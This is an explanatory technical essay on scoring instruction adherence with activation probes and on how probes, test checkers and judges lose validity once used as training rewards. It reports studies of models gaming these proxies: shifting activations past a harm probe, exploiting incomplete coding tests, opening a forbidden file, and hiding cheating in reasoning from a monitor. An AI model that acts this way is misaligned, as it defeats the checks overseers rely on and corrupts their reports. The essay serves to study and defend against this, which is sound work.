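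Suppose a model writes 10,000 emails that should be formal. A probe scores all of them, and people grade 500 chosen at random. In the sample, 80% are formal and the average score is 0.70. The average score of the other 9,500 is 0.66. With λ at 1, the estimate is 80% + 66% − 70% = 76%. Scores are lower outside the sample, so the sample probably included slightly too many formal emails, and the formula lowers the estimate to correct for this.

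If every score were 0.2 too high, both average scores would rise by 0.2 and the estimate would stay the same. The noise experiment's error would cancel similarly, because the graded sample would show the model's true decline. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, the method doesn't need a cut-off or error rates measured on another set of responses.

The weight λ controls how much the scores count. Its best value is the covariance of scores and grades divided by the variance of the scores, reduced slightly if there are few ungraded responses. A score that is uncorrelated with the grades gets a weight of 0, which leaves the plain average of the grades. A score that reliably falls as grades rise still helps, because λ becomes negative. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, prove that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with the best λ it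 is never less precise than grading alone. Researchers have to estimate λ from the graded sample, so these guarantees are only approximate when the sample is small. They also shouldn't use the same grades to train the probe and to correct it, unless they split the data so that each response gets its score from a probe that wasn't trained on it.

### How much grading this saves

With n graded responses and N ungraded ones, the variance of the estimate is

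variance = (variance of the grades / n) × (1 − r² × N / (n + N))

where r is the correlation between scores and grades. If N is much larger than n, the last factor is close to 1 − r². Chen and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb: the share of grading saved is about r².

To apply the rule to a probe, we have to convert its AUROC into a correlation. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, an AUROC of 0.8 means that the average scores of adherent and violating responses are d = 1.19 standard deviations apart. When half the responses adhere, the correlation is

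r = d / √(d² + 4) = 1.19 / √5.42 = 0.51

and r² is 0.26. A researcher who would otherwise grade 1,000 responses could therefore get the same precision from about 740.

Scoring before generation saves less grading when violations are rare, because the same AUROC then corresponds to a lower correlation. This table gives the share of grading saved under the same assumptions.

| AUROC | 50% adhere | 90% adhere | 95% adhere |
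|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 26% | 11% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 45% | 23% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 57% | 33% | 20% |

Strong models follow most simple instructions, so the columns on the right are more realistic for them. Even the perfect forecaster described earlier would save only 19% of the grading, because random sampling limits its AUROC to 0.74. The saving would be about 1% at best with the AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.56 that Heo and colleagues found on unseen instruction types.

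Sorting the prompts by instruction type can save more grading than a probe. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) shows that dividing the data into groups, sampling from each group separately and combining the results can make estimates substantially more precise. In Heo and colleagues' data, Llama-2-7B followed between 19% and 86% of the prompts, depending on the type. Those differences account for about 35% of the variance in its outcomes, so grading an equal number of responses of each type would save about 35% of the grading compared with a fully random sample. By the same calculation as in the table, the probe, with an AUROC of 0.77, would save about 21%. A probe is therefore worth adding only if it helps predict outcomes within each type.

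The graded sample also has to be random. If a system grades only the responses the probe is unsure about, as Google's does, the average grade describes only those responses. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on the method assumes a sampling plan fixed in advance, although newer versions can handle choices that depend on earlier results. A simpler solution is to also grade a small random sample.

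### Which uses gain

Scoring before generation saves the most when a deployed model is scored continuously, mainly because it can help find individual violations. Suppose a company's model writes a million emails a month under a fixed instruction to be formal. To estimate the adherence rate to within about three percentage points, the company needs a judge to grade only about 1,000 random emails, however many the model writes. A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 would save at most 260 of those judgements, and the few hundred labels needed to train it could cancel out the first month's saving. Checking every email for violations would take a million judgements. Using a probe to send the judge only the most suspicious 8% would cut that to 80,000, but some violations would never reach the judge.

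Detailed breakdowns also benefit, since each group needs its own graded sample. Someone who wants a separate adherence rate for each of 50 customers might have to grade 50 times as many responses as for one overall rate. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case and reports efficiency gains of 2.7 to 11 times on eight benchmarks. The gain from a single adherence probe would probably be smaller, because the paper's signals included scores from model judges and comparisons with other models, and its tasks tested for correct answers rather than adherence.

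The AUROC overstates how much the scores help when comparing two models. The benefit depends on how well the difference between the models' scores on a prompt predicts the difference between their grades, as Gao and colleagues show for machine translation. If both models' probes mostly detect how hard a prompt is, their scores rise and fall together, and the difference is a poor predictor of which model did better.

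A fixed benchmark such as IFEval hardly gains at all. Its 541 prompts limit the number of cheap scores. Zhang and colleagues give the gain in precision for such a fixed set as

gain = 1 / (1 − (1 − π) × R²)

where π is the share of the prompts that someone grades and R² is the share of the variance in the grades that the scores explain. If a researcher grades half the prompts and R² is 0.26, the gain is 1.15, so 270 grades are worth about 310. Grading all 541 would be more precise than that. For a small model, writing all the responses takes a few minutes on one modern graphics processor, and the programs then grade them almost for free.

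## What happens when the signal is used in training

Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than a benchmark does. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Yoon and colleagues trained small models to meet constraints, and in most runs they went through 95,373 prompts four times and sampled eight responses each time, or about three million responses per run. A string search can handle that many, but a large judge would be expensive. This makes a cheap probe for something like a formal tone especially tempting in training.

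Training a model on a probe's score can make the probe fail, even if it worked before. Tests done before training only show how well the probe ranks the responses the model writes at that point. Training then favours anything that raises the score, whether or not it improves adherence. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

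### How a score can rise

Suppose a company wants its model to write formal emails and trains it using a probe's score as the reward. The average score may rise because the emails become more formal. It may also rise because the model's activations change, so that the same email now scores higher. Or the model may start writing emails that the probe overrates, for example by padding them with stock phrases.

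A copy of the model from before training helps to tell these apart, because the same probe can read the same emails through either version. In average scores,

rise = (old model on new emails − old model on old emails) + (new model on new emails − old model on new emails)

Suppose the average score rises from 0.60 to 0.90 after training, and the old model gives the new emails 0.75. The new text then accounts for the rise from 0.60 to 0.75, and the changed activations account for the rise from 0.75 to 0.90.

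Only fresh grades can show whether the text written after training is better. If the probe's score rises by 0.15 and graders find that the share of formal emails rose from 60% to 68%, real improvement explains 0.08 of the rise, and the probe's score for the new text is 0.07 too high.

### Three ways to connect a probe to training

A developer can send gradients through the probe, so that training computes how each of the model's weights affects the score and adjusts the weights to improve it. Or the developer can use the score only as a reward, a number attached to a finished response. The probe can read that response through either the model being trained or a frozen copy, whose weights don't change.

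Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write the difference between gradients and rewards as two terms. In simplified form, they are

update = score × (change that makes this text more probable) + (change that raises the score of this same text)

Training with a reward uses only the first term, while training with gradients through the probe also uses the second. The table shows what could raise the score in each set-up.

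| Set-up | Better adherence | Changed activations | Overrated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients through a probe on the trained model | Possible | Possible, and training pushes for it directly | Possible |
| Reward from a probe on the trained model | Possible | Possible as a side effect | Possible |
| Reward from a probe on a frozen copy | Possible | No effect on the score | Possible |

Some probes can't provide a useful reward at all. GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

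advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

A pre-generation score is the same for every response to a prompt, so the numerator is always zero and the model learns nothing from it. The same is true of a probe on finished responses that only recognises the instruction type. A probe used as a reward needs to rank different responses to the same prompt well, and a high AUROC over a mixed set of prompts is weak evidence that it does.

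The experiments with probes mostly concern honesty, harmful answers, factual errors and the quality of generated tasks. Only one involves an explicit instruction, a ban on opening a file. The experiments show how training can affect a probe, but not how reliable a probe for tone or length would remain if it were used in training.

### Fixed and updated probes

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) sent gradients through probes to make models less harmful. They fitted a probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. They then took two models that rarely refused requests and trained them to write text that the probe would score as harmless. A second term in the training objective kept the models close to their original behaviour on ordinary prompts.

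In some runs, Libon and colleagues kept the probe's weights fixed while the model changed. In others, they updated the probe after every training step, or discarded it and fitted a new one. A judge then scored the models' answers to 40 new harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1.

| Linear probe during training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Fixed | 0.61 | 0.53 |
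| Updated after each step | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Fitted from scratch after each step | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With a fixed probe, the training loss fell to zero because the activations for harmful and harmless answers shifted together until both lay on the harmless side of the cut-off. The probe therefore no longer flagged the harmful answers.

A shift like this can make a measured adherence rate wrong without changing AUROC. Suppose a probe gives adherent responses a score of 2 and violations a score of −1, before the sigmoid, and passes anything above 0. If half the responses adhere, the measured rate is 50%, which is correct. If training then adds 3 to every score, adherent responses score 5 and violations score 2. AUROC is still 1 because every adherent response still ranks above every violation, but the measured rate is now 100%.

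Updating the probe required no new grades, because the same 1,500 labelled answers were run through the changed model. The probe could be adjusted as the activations shifted, but it was never trained on the new kinds of text that the model had begun to write. Many of those responses were garbled, especially from Mistral, and others treated a harmful request as if it meant something innocent. Garbled text is harmless, so the judge's low harmfulness scores were correct, but they didn't show that the answers were good.

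The results for honesty were better. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with updated probes and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.70 and 0.75 with two kinds of probe sets. The answers remained coherent. These figures are probably somewhat high, because they selected the checkpoint that did best on those same prompts. They report a comparison with fixed probes only for harmfulness, so the honesty gain doesn't show that updating the probes was necessary.

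Dishonesty also remained almost as decodable after training as before. On examples where a model had been told to lie, newly fitted probes had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 after training, compared with 0.99 before. On MASK, whose prompts measured the improvement, the AUROC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards, so even before training a probe would have been a poor substitute for the judge on those prompts.

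This study tested instruction following only to check for side effects. With the updated linear probe, Mistral's accuracy on 100 IFEval prompts fell from 45% to 39%, and Llama's from 58% to 51%. With so few prompts, drops of this size could be due to chance.

### The original probe after training

A newly fitted probe shows that the information is still in the activations, but a developer who wants to keep using the old probe needs to know whether it still works. Fel and colleagues tested the old probe in all three set-ups.

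In the main experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers to reach a target, and a file it was told not to open contained the target. When only correct answers were rewarded, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated this behavior in every set-up, and the model ended up solving 96% to 98% of the problems without the file. The frozen model was the larger Qwen3.6-35B.

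The model had been told not to open the file, so this is also a small test of instruction following. The probe penalty worked more reliably than discarding every attempt that opened the file, which succeeded in only one of three runs. This isn't quite a fair comparison between a probe and a program, because discarding an attempt removes it from training without penalising it, and a program that logs opened files could subtract a penalty just as the probe did.

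Fel and colleagues also trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to avoid harmful answers, with the internal score as the only reward. The table shows how well the original probe worked in each experiment. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 0.5.

| | Opening the file (balanced accuracy) | Harmful answers (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe before training | 0.98 | 0.87 |
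| After training with gradients through a probe | 0.57 | 0.58–0.64 |
| After training with a reward, from either version of the model | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |
| New probe, fitted after training with gradients | 0.97–0.98 | 0.84–0.86 |

Avoiding gradients did much more to preserve the original probe than freezing the scoring model did. In the harm experiment, the original probe deteriorated whether the probe used for training was fixed or updated. Updating therefore doesn't protect the original probe, although it gives a better training signal. After 400 updates with gradients, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones.

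Gradients don't always damage the signal this much. In an experiment on sycophancy, Fel and colleagues penalised how strongly a model's preferences depended on a sycophancy direction, instead of how strongly that direction appeared in the activations. The original direction's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931.

The harm experiments used one run per setting, so small differences between settings mean little. A bigger limitation is that the trained models reread old text in these tests. The tests can therefore detect changes in the activations, but not whether the probe overrates text the models write after training. An AUROC of 0.85 on old answers, for example, doesn't measure how accurately the probe scores new ones.

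Using the signal only as a reward isn't reliable protection either. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a reward penalty without gradients also shifted the activations a probe reads. They also found that, for both probes and judges, accuracy before training was a poor guide to accuracy during training.

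### Rewards from a frozen copy

When a frozen copy of the model scores the text, the trained model can raise its reward only by writing different text. This removes one way the measure could lose validity, but it also makes the probe an output grader, like the probe on a separate judge that Xie and colleagues used as a reward.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of Gemma 3 12B to train the model to make fewer factual errors in long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled Gemma's claims as supported or invented. Probes learned to find suspicious claims, and Gemma then had to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes on the frozen copy scored how well it had done this. The reward multiplied that score by the copy's written judgements of whether the response was clear and on topic.

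The complete system produced 58% fewer invented claims, but only 10 of those points came from the trained model making fewer errors in its ordinary writing. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the errors that those corrections resolved. The untrained model, with the same error-finding probes and inserted corrections, already produced roughly 31% fewer invented claims. Most of the 58% reduction therefore came from correcting answers at the time of use, so it is weaker evidence of the probes' value as a training reward.

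The reward probes stayed usable. Prasad and colleagues sampled 32 corrections for each suspicious claim and used the probes to select one. The success rate was essentially the same whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model. The model also made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 and 63.6), so it hadn't just become vaguer. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. However, Gemini also graded the final results, so systematic mistakes in its labels could have affected both the probes and the test.

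Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model does not protect against text that the probe overrates. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write coding puzzles that a smaller model could solve in one to three of eight attempts. Running the smaller model on every new puzzle would have been slow, so they used a probe on a frozen copy of the puzzle-writing model to predict whether each puzzle fell in that range. The probe's balanced accuracy was only 0.65, but the share of useful puzzles still rose from 10.1% to 20.0%.

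A program that rejected invalid puzzles contributed to this improvement. The share of valid puzzles rose from 67% to 91%. Among valid puzzles, the useful share rose from about 15% to 22%, and this part of the improvement is plausibly due to the probe. In a comparison run, Wolf and colleagues used the smaller model's real results as the reward. Useful puzzles made up 14.0% of all puzzles in that run, but still only about 15% of the valid ones, so the probe worked better as a reward than the real results it replaced.

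Meanwhile, the puzzles became much more alike. The most common topic accounted for 32% of them before training and 74% afterwards, mostly variations on sorting. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced this share only to 69%, and the share of useful puzzles fell to 17.3%. Similarly, a reward for formal emails could lead the model to send nearly the same email to everyone. The problem wouldn't show up in the adherence rate, because each email would still follow the instruction to be formal.

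When Fel and colleagues used a frozen copy in their harm experiment, the average harm score fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 for both models, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 with Libon and colleagues' method. But the models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% with that method. With longer training, the answers turned into lengthy moralising or repeated refusals, which still received low harm scores.

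### Training on checkers and judges

Output graders also lose validity when used in training. In each run, Yoon and colleagues used programs to check each constraint and reward three million responses accordingly, and a judge rated how well the responses dealt with the original request. The table gives averages over five training runs. The FollowBench column, averaged from the paper's results for each run, is the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint. FollowBench includes constraints that need a judge, so it tests whether the training helped with other kinds of instruction.

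| | IFBench, by program | Answer quality (1–10) | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 | 62.0% |
| Reward from the checker | 44.9% | 2.96 | 59.7% |
| Checker plus a likelihood bonus | 34.6% | 4.59 | 65.0% |

Training on the checker raised the IFBench score by 18 points, while adherence on FollowBench fell slightly. A developer who looked only at IFBench would have concluded that the model had become much better at following instructions. The IFBench verdicts may all be correct, as was the verdict on the earlier answer that contained little except five numbers. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Even answers that had passed before training lost 1.26 quality points on average.

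The likelihood bonus is the closest any of these experiments comes to combining an internal signal with a reward for written constraints. A frozen copy of the model reads the response after the request alone, without the constraints, and computes

average log-likelihood = (1/number of tokens) × Σ log P(token given the request and the earlier tokens)

This method uses the copy's output probabilities instead of a probe, and it measures whether the text looks like a normal answer to the request. The checker still has to measure adherence.

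Simply rewarding high likelihood failed. In Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, so a typical token's probability went from about 22% to 51%. But quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, and responses grew to 1,677 tokens of mostly repetitive text. A frozen copy of the model scored the responses, so changes in activations can't explain any of this.

Yoon and colleagues solved the problem by using the signal to check that a response was normal, rather than as something to maximise. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them, and the likelihoods of these two answers set the lower and upper limits of a range. A response that meets at least one constraint gets a small bonus on top of the checker's reward if its likelihood falls within the range, only the checker's reward if it falls below, and no reward if it falls above.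 Quality in the 1.7B model fell to 2.16 without the lower limit and to 3.51 without the upper limit.

Adding a judge to the reward improved quality, but not always adherence. Yoon and colleagues gave Tülu 3 8B a bonus when a judge rated a response above that judge's average. Before training, the model met every constraint on 65.3% of FollowBench prompts. After training, this fell to 60.3% with the model's original version as judge and 63.3% with a stronger 30B judge, but rose to 67.9% with the likelihood bonus. The stronger judge produced the highest quality ratings of the three rewards, but the final ratings used the same prompt as the judge in training, so they favour the judge rewards.

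In programming, training can make the checker's verdicts wrong. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14B coding model on a deliberately incomplete set of tests and kept the complete set for evaluation. The pass rate on the training tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

Beigi and colleagues also used a measure that was not part of the reward. They asked saved versions of the model whether given solutions were correct, whether the tests would accept them and why, and had two judges score the answers. The scores rose before the model began regularly exploiting gaps in the tests, and they predicted which versions would later do so most. Because the scores were based on the model's written answers, they don't show that an activation probe would also have given an early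 warning. But removing related directions from the activations did reduce the exploitation.

A model's written reasoning can lose validity in the same way. According to Wong and colleagues, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a model penalised when a monitor detects cheating in its reasoning can keep cheating and write reasoning that hides it.

Output grading still has an advantage over a probe on the trained model. A finished response doesn't change when the model's weights do, so anyone can grade it again with better tests or ask a person to read it. Beigi and colleagues could discover the collapse because they had a second set of tests for the same programs. If a probe's score has drifted, rereading the same activations with the same probe will give the same wrong score.

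### Keeping a measure out of training

Developers should keep at least one measure of adherence out of training and recheck it on freshly graded outputs. That measure shouldn't contribute to the reward. Developers also shouldn't use it to select checkpoints or adjust settings, because choosing the best of 30 checkpoints by a score is a mild form of training on that score.

Old labelled responses can show only whether the activations have changed, so the outputs have to be new. Wolf and colleagues followed this part of the rule. They ran the smaller model on newly written puzzles for every reported result and never used the probe's score as evidence of success.

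The company with the formal emails could have people grade 400 random emails after each training run. If about 80% are formal, that gives the adherence rate to within about four percentage points. The same grades show how many formal and informal emails the probe now misjudges, and whether its cut-off still makes sense. Graders should also note whether each email serves its purpose, because in Yoon and colleagues' work the checker scores rose while the answers got worse.

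A probe that passes this check can go back to scoring the emails that nobody grades. If a probe fails, the company needs to refit it on some of the new grades and test it on the rest. If the company keeps changing its training until the graded sample looks good, that sample becomes a target as well, and the final check needs prompts that weren't used in those decisions.
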